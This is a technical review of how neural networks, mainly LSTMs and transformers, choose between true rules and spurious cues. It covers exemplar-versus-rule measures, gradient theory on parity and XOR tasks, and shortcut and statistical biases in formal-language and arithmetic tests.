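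A comparison between architectures therefore needs many seeds. Suppose 70 percent of an architecture's seeds lead to the hierarchical rule and the rest to the linear one. With five training runs, researchers would have about a one in six chance of getting mostly linear results and reporting the opposite preference. With 100 runs, the estimated share has a standard error of less than 5 percentage points, so the differences of 90 points or more between LSTMs and transformers in count or memorize can't be due to chance variation between seeds.

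Running more seeds doesn't show whether a result depends on the chosen settings. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers and the sizes of the networks, and report only 3 reversals of preference among 136 combinations. That count leaves out large changes that stop short of a reversal. For example, the share of LSTMs without attention that counted after an example of length 40 fell from 100 percent with one layer to 6 percent with ten. Without dropout, the same kind of LSTM favored memorization even with one layer. The claim that LSTMs count and transformers memorize is accurate for the study's main settings, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to LSTMs in general.

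## Telling a preference for one feature from reliance on stored examples

A network that follows the 2 instead of the 1 may do so because the 2 is easier to learn. It may also compare each new sequence with its training examples and use everything they have in common, whether or not the rule needs it. Dasgupta and colleagues designed three training conditions to separate these possibilities. They call a preference for one feature over another a *feature-level bias*. The second bias they test is in how a learner uses the features it has learned. A *rule-based* learner uses as few features as the labels require, while an *exemplar-based* learner classifies a new case by its overall similarity to earlier ones. Psychologists have found both kinds of generalization in people.

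### Three training sets and a green circle

In their example with coloured shapes, colour alone determines whether a shape is a "dax" or a "fep". Every learner then has to label a green circle, which none of the training sets contains.

| Training condition | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Purple circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | dax (50%) | absent | fep (50%) |
| Zero shot | dax (50%) | fep (50%) | absent |
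| Partial exposure | dax (50%) | fep (25%) | fep (25%) |

After cue-conflict training, a rule-based learner labels the green circle "dax" if it picked colour and "fep" if it picked shape. For an exemplar-based learner, the circle is equally similar to both groups, because it shares its colour with the daxes and its shape with the feps. Without a preference for either feature, both learners give each label 50 percent of the time on average.

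In the zero-shot condition, all the training objects are diamonds, so only colour distinguishes daxes from feps. Both learners label the green circle a "dax" because it shares its colour with the daxes and nothing with the feps.

Partial exposure adds purple circles. Diamonds now have both names, so shape alone no longer fits the labels. The rule-based learner therefore uses colour and answers "dax". For the exemplar-based learner, green diamonds and purple circles are tied again. If it adds up similarity over all examples, "dax" has a slight advantage because green diamonds are twice as common, but its score still can't exceed 67 percent.

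Dasgupta and colleagues turn these predictions into two measures, both based on accuracy on the held-out combination:

feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule propensity (EvR) = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

Partial exposure and the number task with "spurious only" counterexamples both leave out the "target only" cell. In partial exposure, that cell is the green circle, with diamonds in the role of the 2. The conjunction "green and diamond" therefore fits every training label here too. A learner that follows it labels the green circle a "fep" and scores 0 percent, so its EvR can be higher than that of a learner that compares examples.

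### What the measure responds to

Dasgupta and colleagues first tested EvR on points in a plane, where the two coordinates were equally easy to learn. Logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, had an EvR of zero. A Gaussian process, which predicts from distances to the training points, had a high EvR, and small neural networks fell in between. When they gave logistic regression the product of the two coordinates as an extra input, its EvR rose clearly above zero. Logistic regression stores no training examples, so EvR measures how many features enter a decision, not whether the model looks up stored examples.

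Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain how combinations of features can weaken a model's learned rule. They analyse kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to the training inputs. For an unseen pair of features, such a model can only add up a value for each feature. On the training pairs, it can also use a value for the combination, which accounts for part of the output that the single features would otherwise have to account for. They call this a "memorization leak".

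A small calculation shows the effect on the green circle. The model has one input for each colour and each shape, codes "dax" as +1 and "fep" as −1, and uses the smallest weights that fit the training labels exactly. Its output for the green circle is 0 after cue conflict and 1 after zero shot or partial exposure. Adding an input for each colour-shape combination changes the output to 0 after cue conflict, 0.5 after zero shot and 0.29 after partial exposure. The model still answers "dax" after partial exposure, but by a smaller margin than after zero shot, so noise can more easily reverse the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory also captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network.

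### Film reviews and faces

For text, Dasgupta and colleagues used IMDb film reviews. The label was the review's sentiment, and the spurious feature was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and equally often in favourable and unfavourable ones. They selected reviews to create the three conditions and trained a one-layer LSTM with 20 hidden units, using 20 seeds. They excluded models with validation accuracy below 80 percent.

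| Training condition | Accuracy on the held-out combination |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | 84% |
| Partial exposure | 30.1% |

The LSTM strongly preferred the word to the sentiment (a feature-level bias of −0.3), and its EvR was 0.54. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it relies on exemplars. The LSTM can't have followed the word alone after partial exposure, because that rule labels only 75 percent of the training reviews correctly, which is below the 80 percent cut-off. But 30.1 percent is also well below a tie, so the preference for the word must have contributed to that result.

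An exemplar-based learner with unequal weights reproduces these numbers fairly well. Suppose that a mismatch in sentiment multiplies similarity by s, a mismatch in the word multiplies it by w, and the learner chooses each label in proportion to its total similarity. The expected accuracies are

cue conflict: w / (w + s)

zero shot: 1 / (1 + s)

partial exposure: 2w / (2w + s + sw)

The first two measured accuracies give s ≈ 0.19 and w ≈ 0.05, which predicts 32 percent after partial exposure. With equal weights (s = w = 0.19), the zero-shot accuracy would be the same, but the EvR would fall from about 0.5 to 0.21. On this account, more than half of the LSTM's EvR comes from its preference for the word. One correct prediction from two fitted values supports the account only modestly, but the calculation shows that a large EvR need not mean a large exemplar bias.

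The image experiments deal with this problem better because they cover several pairs of features. Dasgupta and colleagues trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. They used six pairs of attributes, such as "male" and "high cheekbones", and 18 network sizes with 30 runs each. Partial exposure never gave significantly better accuracy than zero shot. EvR varied with feature-level bias, but the fitted line still gave a positive EvR for a pair with no feature preference, which is their best evidence for two separate biases.

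Extra examples with correct labels can therefore lower accuracy. Blond men are rare in CelebA. When the task was to recognise men, leaving blond women out of the training set raised a small network's accuracy on blond men from 60.2 to 75.1 percent. When the task was to recognise blond hair, leaving out men with other hair colours raised accuracy on blond men from 49.8 to 68.2 percent.

### Why worst-group accuracy can't separate the biases

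Researchers often measure reliance on spurious features by worst-group accuracy. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) group the data by label and spurious attribute, and record the highest error in any group. They describe the training data by the majority fraction, the share of examples in which the spurious attribute matches the label. Dasgupta and colleagues object that the bias behind a model's answers can't be identified from either number.

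Three invented learners illustrate the objection. The table gives their average accuracy on the worst of the four colour-shape groups.

| Learner | Cue conflict | Zero shot | Partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one feature that fits, chosen at random if both do | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Compares examples on both features equally | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses on every combination it has not seen | 50% | 50% | 50% |

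After cue-conflict training, the learner that uses one feature and the learner that compares examples have the same average score. When purple diamonds are added to the training set, the one-feature learner names every green circle correctly, while the learner that compares examples stays at 50 percent. Individual runs would reveal the difference even without the purple diamonds, since the one-feature learner scores either 0 or 100 percent in each run. The learner that guesses has an EvR of 0, the same as a perfect rule-follower, so EvR is only informative when zero-shot accuracy is high.

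Sagawa and colleagues want to know how badly a model performs on its worst group, so worst-group accuracy suits their question. Their results also include a use of memory that fits neither of the two types. In a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, the spurious attribute matched the label 90 percent of the time. Very large models fitted every training example but got about 55 percent of the worst group wrong, compared with 28.5 percent for the best smaller model. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the large models used the spurious feature as their general rule and memorized the exceptions.

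The argument about correlation is less convincing. The correlation between colour and shape under partial exposure is 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues trained other networks on data with the same correlation but different proportions of the four combinations, and accuracy on the held-out combination came close to the zero-shot level. They infer that EvR is distinct from sensitivity to spurious correlation. But the new training sets contained examples of the test combination, up to an eighth of all examples in the CelebA version. This was unavoidable because, if the two names are equally common, there are no green circles, and a share p of the feps are circles, the correlation is √(p / (2 − p)), which equals 0.58 only at p = 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that a single correlation coefficient doesn't determine how a model generalizes, but not how much of the partial-exposure effect comes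 from the correlation.

### Rules in the weights, examples in the prompt

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) applied partial exposure to transformers. A transformer can store labels in its weights during training or take them from examples in its current input (*in-context learning*). Small transformers trained from scratch always followed the one-feature rule when the labels were in their weights. When they had to take the labels from the input, they split evenly between the two candidate labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. They did not choose a third label that was also available, so they were not guessing at random.

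A language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, was partly rule-based even in context. Chan and colleagues gave it sentences such as "a red triangle is hib" and asked it to name an unseen combination. It followed the predictive feature more often than in a control without the extra example. This effect was smaller in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion. Chan and colleagues suggest that large models pick up a tendency towards rules from the structure of language. In support, they made a small transformer rule-based in context by training it on sequences that required the rule.

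Learning through weights does not always generalize more broadly, though. The LSTM trained on film reviews also learned its labels through its weights, and it did badly after partial exposure. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that fine-tuned language models can fail at simple reversals of relations they were trained on, and that in-context learning generalizes better in some cases.

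### People and transformers on the same task

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, gave the same task to 530 people, over a series of experiments, and to small transformers. People saw a picture surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits. The central picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct answer was the digit three steps clockwise from that copy. Nobody told them this rule, but they received feedback after every training trial. They could also memorize the answers, since each picture always had the same correct digit.

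The experimenters varied how often pictures recurred. The picture of rank k appeared with a probability proportional to 1/k^α, for α = 0, 1, 2 or 4. In 150 trials, α = 0 gave 150 different central pictures, while α = 4 gave one picture 139 times, another 9 times and a third twice. One test used new pictures, which could be answered only with the rule, and another used old pictures without a copy in the ring, which could be answered only from memory. Chance accuracy was 10 percent in both tests.

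| Test | People, α = 0 | People, α = 4 | Transformers, α = 0 | Transformers, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule works | 85.7% | 17.0% | almost 100% | about 10% |
| Only memory works | 7.3% | 97.4% | about 10% | almost 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1. In a third test, the ring indicated a different digit from the one learned in training, and the answers shifted from the rule to memory in the same way. LSTMs learned the training task but did not learn to use the ring reliably.

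For people, the two extremes are weak tests of inductive bias. At α = 0 no central picture recurred, so memorizing could not help, and at α = 4 a person who memorized one digit was right in 93 percent of trials. The transformers' result at α = 0 is more informative. They trained on 640,000 sequences from a fixed set of pictures, so each picture must have recurred dozens of times, yet they learned the rule rather than the individual answers.

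Very few transformers or people mastered both strategies under these distributions. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield then drew half of the trials from the uniform distribution and half from the one with α = 2, in mixed order. With this mixture, 62 percent of the transformers and 34 percent of the people did well on both tests.

People and transformers differed when the two halves came one after the other. Transformers that started with varied pictures learned the rule, then lost it as they memorized the repeated ones. Those that started with repeated pictures lost what they had memorized. People who started with varied pictures did better on the rule test than those who started with repeated ones, and equally well on the memory test. (The methods section reverses the two orders, but the results and discussion both match the description here.) Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield had predicted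 the advantage on the rule test, and the data were about five times as likely with the effect as without it (a Bayes factor of 5.3). For a combined score on both tests, the Bayes factor was 0.97, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the order helped people master both strategies.

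## Why training favours the easier feature: results on Boolean tasks

The LSTM in the number task needed far more counterexamples when the true rule was hard to detect, but the experiment didn't show what happens during training to cause this. Researchers can calculate this training process when the inputs are bits. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would fall if that weight changed slightly. The model therefore learns a feature sooner when its weights have larger gradients. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use this relationship to study how an easy cue affects the learning of a harder true rule.

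### Parities and staircases

Each input is a string of bits with the values +1 and −1. The label is a function of one group of bits, the spurious feature is a simpler function of a second group, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. The experimenter sets how often the two functions disagree. This share is the counterexample rate, written here as q. With q = 0.5 there is no correlation, and with q = 0 the two features are perfectly confounded. (Papers on this topic use λ, some for the share that disagrees and some for the share that agrees.)

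*Parity* is the product of a set of bits, each +1 or −1. The parity of +1, −1, −1 is +1, and changing any one of the three bits turns it into −1. Someone who knows only two of the bits can't do better than guess, because the third is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A network therefore gains nothing from learning part of a parity, and the time it needs to learn the whole function grows exponentially with the number of bits.

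A *staircase* function does reward partial learning. It adds the terms x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, and the label is +1 if the sum is at least zero. The first bit alone predicts the label better than chance, and a network that has learned it can learn the next term more easily. Qiu and colleagues consider this more typical of real data.

For any q above 0, every string of bits can occur in training, so by the corollary of Zhou and colleagues, the best summary of the training data contains no spurious feature. The main experiments also generate new examples throughout training, so the network can't memorize a small sample. If the network still follows the cue, the cause must be how training proceeds.

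### How long the cue delays the true rule

The network has two layers and 100 neurons. Qiu and colleagues test it on data in which the cue and the true rule agree half of the time. They measure the correlation between the network's answers and the correct labels by averaging the product of the two. The correlation is 1 for a network that has learned the true rule and 0 for one that follows the cue. They count how many rounds of 10,000 examples the network needs to reach a correlation of 0.95, or 97.5 percent accuracy.

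The network took longer to learn the true rule when the cue was simpler, and even a cue almost as complex as the true rule caused a delay. Strengthening the cue's correlation with the label had little effect on training time up to a certain point, then increased it steeply. Even when the cue was right in 99 percent of examples, the network eventually learned the true rule perfectly. It learned the rule less reliably from a limited training set. Many runs on parities ended with a low correlation with the true rule, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

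When the cue was a 4-bit parity and the true rule was a 10-bit parity, the network learned the cue first and the rule later. With staircases of 7 and 14 bits, it learned both at the same time. Learning both at once is a problem for methods that stop training early and treat the misclassified examples as the counterexamples. On the staircase task, the examples selected this way overlapped little with the real counterexamples.

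### The gradient at the start of training

Qiu and colleagues calculate the first gradient for a parity cue over s bits and a true parity over c bits, out of n bits in total. For a suitable group of neurons, the gradients on the two kinds of bits differ from those on irrelevant bits by

cue: (½ − q) · |ξ(s − 1) − ξ(s + 1)|

true rule: ½ · |ξ(c − 1) − ξ(c + 1)|

Here ξ(k) is the correlation between a majority vote of all n bits and the parity of k of them. The majority vote appears because a neuron with equal weights switches on when most of its inputs are positive. For large n, ξ(k) shrinks by a factor of about √n with each bit added to the parity, so the cue's gradient is larger by a factor of roughly (1 − 2q) · n^((c − s)/2).

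For parities of 4 and 10 bits out of 21, the exact coefficients make the gradient on each of the cue's bits about 20 · (1 − 2q) times as large as on each of the true rule's bits, or about 16 times as large at q = 0.1. The two gradients are equal when the cue is right in just over 52 percent of examples.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that this crossover partly explains why training time rises steeply beyond a certain correlation strength. But in this example, the cue's gradient becomes larger while the correlation is still too weak to slow training much, so most of the steep rise probably comes from what happens after the network has learned the cue.

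### Why well-classified examples stop contributing

The usual classification loss weights each example's contribution to the gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.99 counts a fiftieth as much as one with p = 0.5.

Suppose that one part of the network has learned the cue and the rest has learned nothing. The best it can do is to give the label suggested by the cue a probability of 1 − q, because the cue is right that often. The examples where the cue is right make up a share 1 − q of the data and have a weight of q each. The counterexamples make up a share q and have a weight of 1 − q each. Each group thus contributes q(1 − q), or 2q(1 − q) together. In an untrained network every example has a weight of ½, so the gradient for the true feature is now only

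2q(1 − q) / ½ = 4q(1 − q)

times as large as it would be without the correlation.

This factor is 0.96 at q = 0.4, 0.36 at q = 0.1 and 0.04 at q = 0.01. It hardly changes while the correlation is weak, then falls quickly as the correlation strengthens, much like the learning speeds in the experiments. Because the two groups now have equal total weight, the cue is no longer correlated with the network's remaining errors, and the cue's weights stop growing. The network continues to learn the true feature, but slowly.

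The factor depends on the network splitting cleanly into a part that has learned the cue and a remainder with almost no output. Qiu and colleagues prove that a modified procedure, which trains one layer at a time, can learn a parity cue, but they do not prove that ordinary training produces this split.

### A proof for XOR and a one-bit cue

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse ordinary training from random initial weights on a very small task of this kind. The true rule is exclusive-or (XOR), a two-bit parity up to sign, which gives the label +1 if the first two bits differ and −1 if they are equal. The cue is the third bit, which equals the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The other d − 3 bits are noise.

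Each neuron in the two-layer network takes a weighted sum of the bits, replaces a negative sum with zero, and multiplies the result by an output weight. Both layers train together on fresh batches of examples.

#### Phase I: the cue gets ahead

The first phase begins with a very short stage in which each neuron's weight on the third bit takes the same sign as its output weight. If both weights are positive, the neuron responds more strongly when the third bit is +1 and pushes the network's answer towards +1; if both are negative, it responds more strongly when the bit is −1 and pushes the answer towards −1. After this stage, all neurons push the answer towards the cue.

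The cue weights then grow exponentially, since each step adds an amount proportional to their current size. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but the cue has a large head start. Each step also adds a small amount that does not depend on the weight's size, and this amount is smaller for XOR by a factor of about √d. Neither of the first two bits predicts the label on its own, so the gradient towards XOR is small until a neuron combines them. By the end of the phase, the network almost always outputs the third bit.

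#### Phase II: the true feature gets too little gradient

The second phase takes up most of the training. Its analysis uses the *margin*, the network's output multiplied by the correct label, which is positive when the answer is right. Examples where the cue is right now have a margin of about γ, and counterexamples have a margin of about −γ. The growth rate of the cue weights is proportional to

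(1 − q) / (1 + e^γ) − q / (1 + e^(−γ)).

The first term comes from the examples where the cue is right and the second from the counterexamples. When γ reaches 3, each example where the cue is right has a weight of 0.05 and each counterexample has a weight of 0.95. The two terms balance at γ = log((1 − q)/q), which is also the output of the best cue-only predictor in the calculation by Qiu and colleagues.

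If counterexamples are extremely rare, the cue weights are still growing towards this balance when the analysed training period ends. By then, the examples where the cue is right contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Each counterexample has nearly full weight in the gradient, but there are too few to make the XOR weights grow much.

#### What the theorem covers

The main theorem is that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100 percent where the cue and the rule agree and 0 percent where they conflict. It applies at about the point in training when such a network would have learned XOR if there were no cue, according to an earlier proof by Margalit Glasgow.

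The theorem requires q to shrink faster than 1/log d, so the share of counterexamples must approach zero as the strings get longer. The analysis of Phase I doesn't need this condition. The theorem describes the network at a particular time, so it doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later. The result is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually succeeding at q = 0.01.

LaBonte and Muthukumar show the same phases in a simulation with 100 bits, 10 neurons and q = 0.1. The proof requires the number of neurons to grow faster than log⁵ d, which is about 2,000 at d = 100. The simulation therefore suggests that the mechanism also operates in much smaller networks than the theorem covers.

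#### When counterexamples stay common

The evidence is preliminary for a counterexample rate that stays fixed as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the cue weights to overshoot the balance point and then shrink, which gives XOR a chance to grow. In their simulations with large enough q, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups of examples correctly.

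They have a proof for this case only for an idealised single neuron. If the neuron's XOR weight starts at w₀ and γ* = log((1 − q)/q), the XOR weight overtakes the cue weight at time

log(√γ* / w₀) / (2q(1 − q)γ*),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The table shows what this formula gives for w₀ = 0.01, next to the factor from Qiu and colleagues.

| Counterexample rate q | Gradient left for the true feature, 4q(1 − q) | Time until XOR overtakes the cue |
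|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96% | 21 |
| 10% | 36% | 13 |
| 1% | 4% | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 404 |

When fewer than 10 percent of examples are counterexamples, reducing their share further greatly lengthens the wait. But the formula also gives a longer wait at 40 percent than at 10 percent, although a weaker cue should do less harm. This happens because the model is simplified by setting the neuron's output weight equal to its cue weight. A weak cue therefore leaves the neuron with a small output weight, which slows its learning of XOR. This makes the formula unreliable for weak correlations.

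### When the true feature has the head start

Standard training can also lead a transformer to rely almost exclusively on causes and filter out a spurious cue, as in Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026), *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*. The cue is an effect of what the model is predicting, just as smoke helps predict a fire without causing it. The theory covers a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain.

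The result requires strongly correlated causal features and a condition that makes one causal direction dominate. Weights along this direction grow rapidly while the others stay small, which Zhang and colleagues call "occupation". The transformer's attention then shifts towards the causes and away from their effects, which they call "crowding-out". They prove that training converges to such a predictor and support the result with experiments on simulated data, images and text.

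| | Qiu and colleagues | LaBonte and Muthukumar | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | two-layer network | two-layer network | simplified transformer |
| True feature | parity or staircase over several bits | XOR of two bits | causes in a minimal causal chain |
| Spurious feature | simpler function of other bits | one other bit | an effect in the chain |
| What is strongly correlated | cue and label | cue and label | causal features |
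| Result | the network learns the true feature more slowly | the cue dominates throughout the period analysed | the network drops the cue |

These results are compatible because they hold under different conditions. In all of them, the feature that grows first seems to hold back the rest. In the XOR task, the cue grows first because the individual bits of the true feature carry no information about the label. In the causal chain, a cause grows first. If this reading is correct, a feature's early lead matters more than whether it belongs to the true rule. One could test this by making the label in a causal chain the XOR of two independent causes. Neither cause would then have an early lead, so the transformer should favour the effect.

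The training data can also change which feature a model favours within a single task. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) theoretically analyses a single-layer transformer that learns to copy the output that goes with a trigger token. The model can learn the general rule, which is to find an earlier occurrence of the trigger, or take a shortcut and rely on position. Varying the distance between occurrences weakens the positional signal and discourages the shortcut, while adding more trigger tokens weakens the signal for the general rule.

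### Absent from the network, or present but unused

A network that follows the cue on every conflict example may have failed to learn the true feature, or it may compute the feature internally but give it too little weight in the output. To tell these cases apart, Qiu and colleagues freeze the network's inner layer and retrain only the output layer on up to 2,000 examples in which the cue no longer predicts the label. They then measure how strongly the network's output correlates with the true rule on new examples. If the correlation rises sharply, the inner layer already contained usable information about the true feature.

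Retraining the output layer consistently improved the networks' results, most of all early in training. Most neurons specialised in either the cue or the true feature, and retraining helped by giving the cue neurons much less weight relative to the others. This suggests that early in training the networks had at least partly learned the true feature, but it had little influence on their answers.

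This test can overstate what a network has learned, because a new output layer may construct an easy feature from neurons that training never adapted to it. Training only the output layer of an otherwise untrained network would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect. The effect is probably small for a ten-bit parity, since 100 random neurons are unlikely to approximate it well.

LaBonte and Muthukumar can measure the XOR weights directly because they know which combination of input weights represents XOR. When counterexamples are extremely rare, these weights barely grow, so retraining the output layer would recover little. In their simulations with more counterexamples, some neurons represent XOR while others continue to represent the cue. A score near zero on a cue-conflict test is therefore not enough to determine whether a remedy needs to change the whole network or only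 its output layer.

Conversely, a network that has learned the true rule may still retain the cue. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training the output layer to predict the cue instead. At q = 0.4, the cue faded as the network learned the rule. With fewer counterexamples, it remained even after long training and with a penalty on large weights. LaBonte and Muthukumar observed that the cue never disappeared completely, even with many counterexamples, but they looked at weights in a simpler task, so the two findings don't necessarily disagree.

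Qiu and colleagues explain the persistence with a simplified network whose output is A times the true feature plus B times the cue. Its average loss is

−(1 − q) · log φ(A + B) − q · log φ(A − B), with φ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

For any fixed A, the best B is positive if the cue agrees with the label more often than not. Setting the derivative to zero shows that as A grows without limit, the best B approaches ½ · log((1 − q)/q), half of its value at A = 0. At q = 0.1, it falls from 2.2 towards 1.1. They write that B would go to 0 in this limit, so the case for persistence is stronger than they claim.

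In such a network the cue still affects the output, but it never changes an answer as long as B is smaller than A. The network would score 100 percent on a cue-conflict test but be less confident there than on examples where the cue and the rule agree. Comparing its confidence on the two kinds of examples would reveal the cue's influence, even though accuracy would not.

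## Formal languages and algorithmic tasks, and regularities nobody planted

In most of the tasks so far, the experimenters chose the misleading cue, so they knew what to remove from the test set. But any program that generates training examples also produces correlations that nobody chose, and an in-distribution test can't detect whether a network relies on them. Formal languages and arithmetic are good places to look for these correlations because the rules are simple enough that researchers can work out what other patterns the training data contain.

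### An automaton with two states

A *formal language* is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. It is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it. The automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine which state it moves to, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

Dan, Bastani and Roth (2022), in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages*, mainly study the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of zeros. Two states are enough:

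| Current state | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | moves to odd | stays in even |
| Odd (accepting) | moves to even | stays in odd |

On the string 0100, the automaton moves to odd, stays there, moves to even and returns to odd, so it accepts the string. The rule is Boolean parity again, but here the strings vary in length. A network with one bit of memory could follow the automaton on strings of any length.

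### How accuracy falls as the generator changes

Dan and colleagues also use the automaton to generate strings. In each state it outputs a 0, outputs a 1 or stops, with fixed probabilities. For the accepted strings in the training set, these are:

| State | Outputs 0 | Outputs 1 | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Odd | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

For the shifted test, they raise the probability of a 1 from 0.2 to a higher value δ in both states and lower the probability of a 0 by the same amount. The rule stays the same, so this is covariate shift. The distance between the original and shifted generators is the sum of the absolute differences between a state's old and new probabilities, which is 2(δ − 0.2) for either state and goes up to 1.3 in their experiments. The rejected strings come from a separate generator, which they leave unchanged.

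A small LSTM trained on 3,200 strings, half accepted and half rejected, scored 100 percent on the in-distribution test but only about 66 percent at a distance of 1.3. Training on more strings from the same generator did not raise the lower score. The next table shows the mean squared error of the network's probabilities at smaller distances. A network that always gave a probability of 50 percent would have an error of 0.25. The number of zeros is calculated from the generator's probabilities.

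| δ | Distance | Average zeros per accepted string | Error of the ordinary LSTM | Error of the LSTM also trained on states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 0.000005 | 0.000003 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 11 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 | 0.073 | 0.008 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.262 | 0.051 |

Dan and colleagues prove that the error on the shifted test can't exceed the error on the training distribution plus the distance between the two distributions over whole strings. Small changes in a state's probabilities add up along a string, so their worst-case bound on the error grows exponentially with length. For a learner that predicts each state from the previous one, the bound grows only with the square of the length. If the state probabilities change by ε, the two bounds for strings of ten symbols are about 41,000ε and 200ε. An error rate can't exceed 1, so even the second bound is informative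 only when ε is below 0.005. They therefore also estimated the distances by sampling, and the ordinary LSTM's error was much lower than the resulting estimate of the bound.

The last column of the table shows the effect of also training the LSTM to predict the automaton's state after every symbol, which brought it closer to the second kind of learner. On three related languages, where the number of zeros must be a multiple of 3, 4 or 5, this raised accuracy at a distance of 1.3 from about 65 percent to between 93 and 99 percent. The method requires knowing the automaton in advance. Training the network to count zeros instead improved its accuracy on the odd-zeros language by only 5 to 8 percent.

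#### What the LSTM may have learned instead

Half of the shifted test consists of strings that the LSTM should reject, produced by the unchanged generator. If the LSTM still classified all of those correctly, an overall accuracy of 66 percent means that it accepted only about 32 percent of the strings it should have accepted. This is well below chance, so something about the shifted strings made it reject them.

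Dan and colleagues describe the shifted strings as longer on average, but under the probabilities they print, accepted strings average 19 symbols at every value of δ. This is because the generator visits each state ten times on average and outputs a symbol on every visit except the last one overall. Only the mix of symbols changes, from 15 zeros in 19 symbols to 2 at δ = 0.85.

The rejected strings may explain why this mattered. According to the printed probabilities, zeros make up about 35 percent of their symbols, compared with 79 percent in the accepted training strings and 11 percent in the accepted strings at δ = 0.85. A network that had partly learned to accept strings made mostly of zeros would do well in training and then reject most of the shifted strings. Nobody planted this cue, and it may not exist, because the printed matrix could contain a mistake. Swapping two of its entries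 would make it the mirror image of the matrix for accepted strings. Both kinds of training string would then have 79 percent zeros, and the below-chance result would need a different explanation. Testing shifted rejected strings would help check for the cue, because a network that used the share of zeros would get nearly all of them right.

A further experiment doesn't settle the matter. Dan and colleagues report that a network trained at δ = 0.2 generalizes well to δ = 0.8, while one trained at δ = 0.8 fails at δ = 0.2. They again explain this by length. But the network in the main experiment was also trained at δ = 0.2, and the table gives its error at δ = 0.8 as 0.262. Their description probably swaps the two training sets.

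### Regularities that come with the task

Some correlations remain even if the training set contains every possible example. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained a very small transformer on all additions of two 2-digit numbers. The largest sum is 99 + 99 = 198, so the hundreds digit is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column carries. "Write the hundreds digit" and "write whether there was a carry" are therefore the same rule on the whole training set. They differ on 345 + 213, where the hundreds digit is 5 and the tens column doesn't carry.

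Shintani found several separate causes for the transformer's failure on 3-digit addition. The first was layout: the model had learned a vector for each absolute position in the text, and its accuracy collapsed when the numbers moved to the positions of a 3-digit problem. Training on mixed layouts reduced this problem. Shintani then found that the hundreds position behaved like a carry flag. Adding targeted carry examples reversed the model's preference there, while adding the same amount of other data did not. A single accuracy figure for 3-digit addition would not have distinguished these failures.

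Logic problems have built-in regularities too. If a problem consists of facts and if-then rules, adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable. The answer therefore tends to be "provable" more often when a problem has more rules, and a network can guess it from the number of rules without deriving anything. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Honghua Zhang et al., 2022) discusses statistical features of this kind.

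Such a regularity may remain in an out-of-distribution test if the test strings are longer than the training strings but come from the same kind of generator. Kirk (2026), in *Statistical Bias Leads to Overestimated OOD Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, introduced and varied statistical biases in several synthetic tasks and found that transformers relied heavily on them, which can make their out-of-distribution generalization look better than it is. The origin of this work is unclear. *Generalization vs. Memorization in the Presence of Statistical Biases in Transformers* (Mitros, 2024) has almost the same abstract, and neither paper's public record explains how the two are related. Administrators removed the 2024 preprint because the submitter had no right to agree to the licence, and they noted that its author list was truncated.

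Researchers often vary only length in such tests. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) tests transformers on simple string-editing functions and finds that other structural properties, such as the length of segments within the string, may matter as much. The transformers often generalized to shorter strings but did badly on longer ones. The paper's hypothesis is that the transformers learn the algorithm and these structural patterns at the same time, and often follow the patterns when the two conflict.

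### Choosing strings that expose a partial rule

A network that has learned only part of a rule can score very well if the negative examples are easy to reject. For example, if the language consists of 01 repeated any number of times, a network might check only whether the first five symbols are 01010. It accepts every string in the language and rejects 31 out of 32 random strings, so it scores 98 percent on a balanced test with random strings as the negative examples. But if the negative examples are 100-symbol strings from the language with one randomly chosen symbol changed, it rejects only 5 percent of them.

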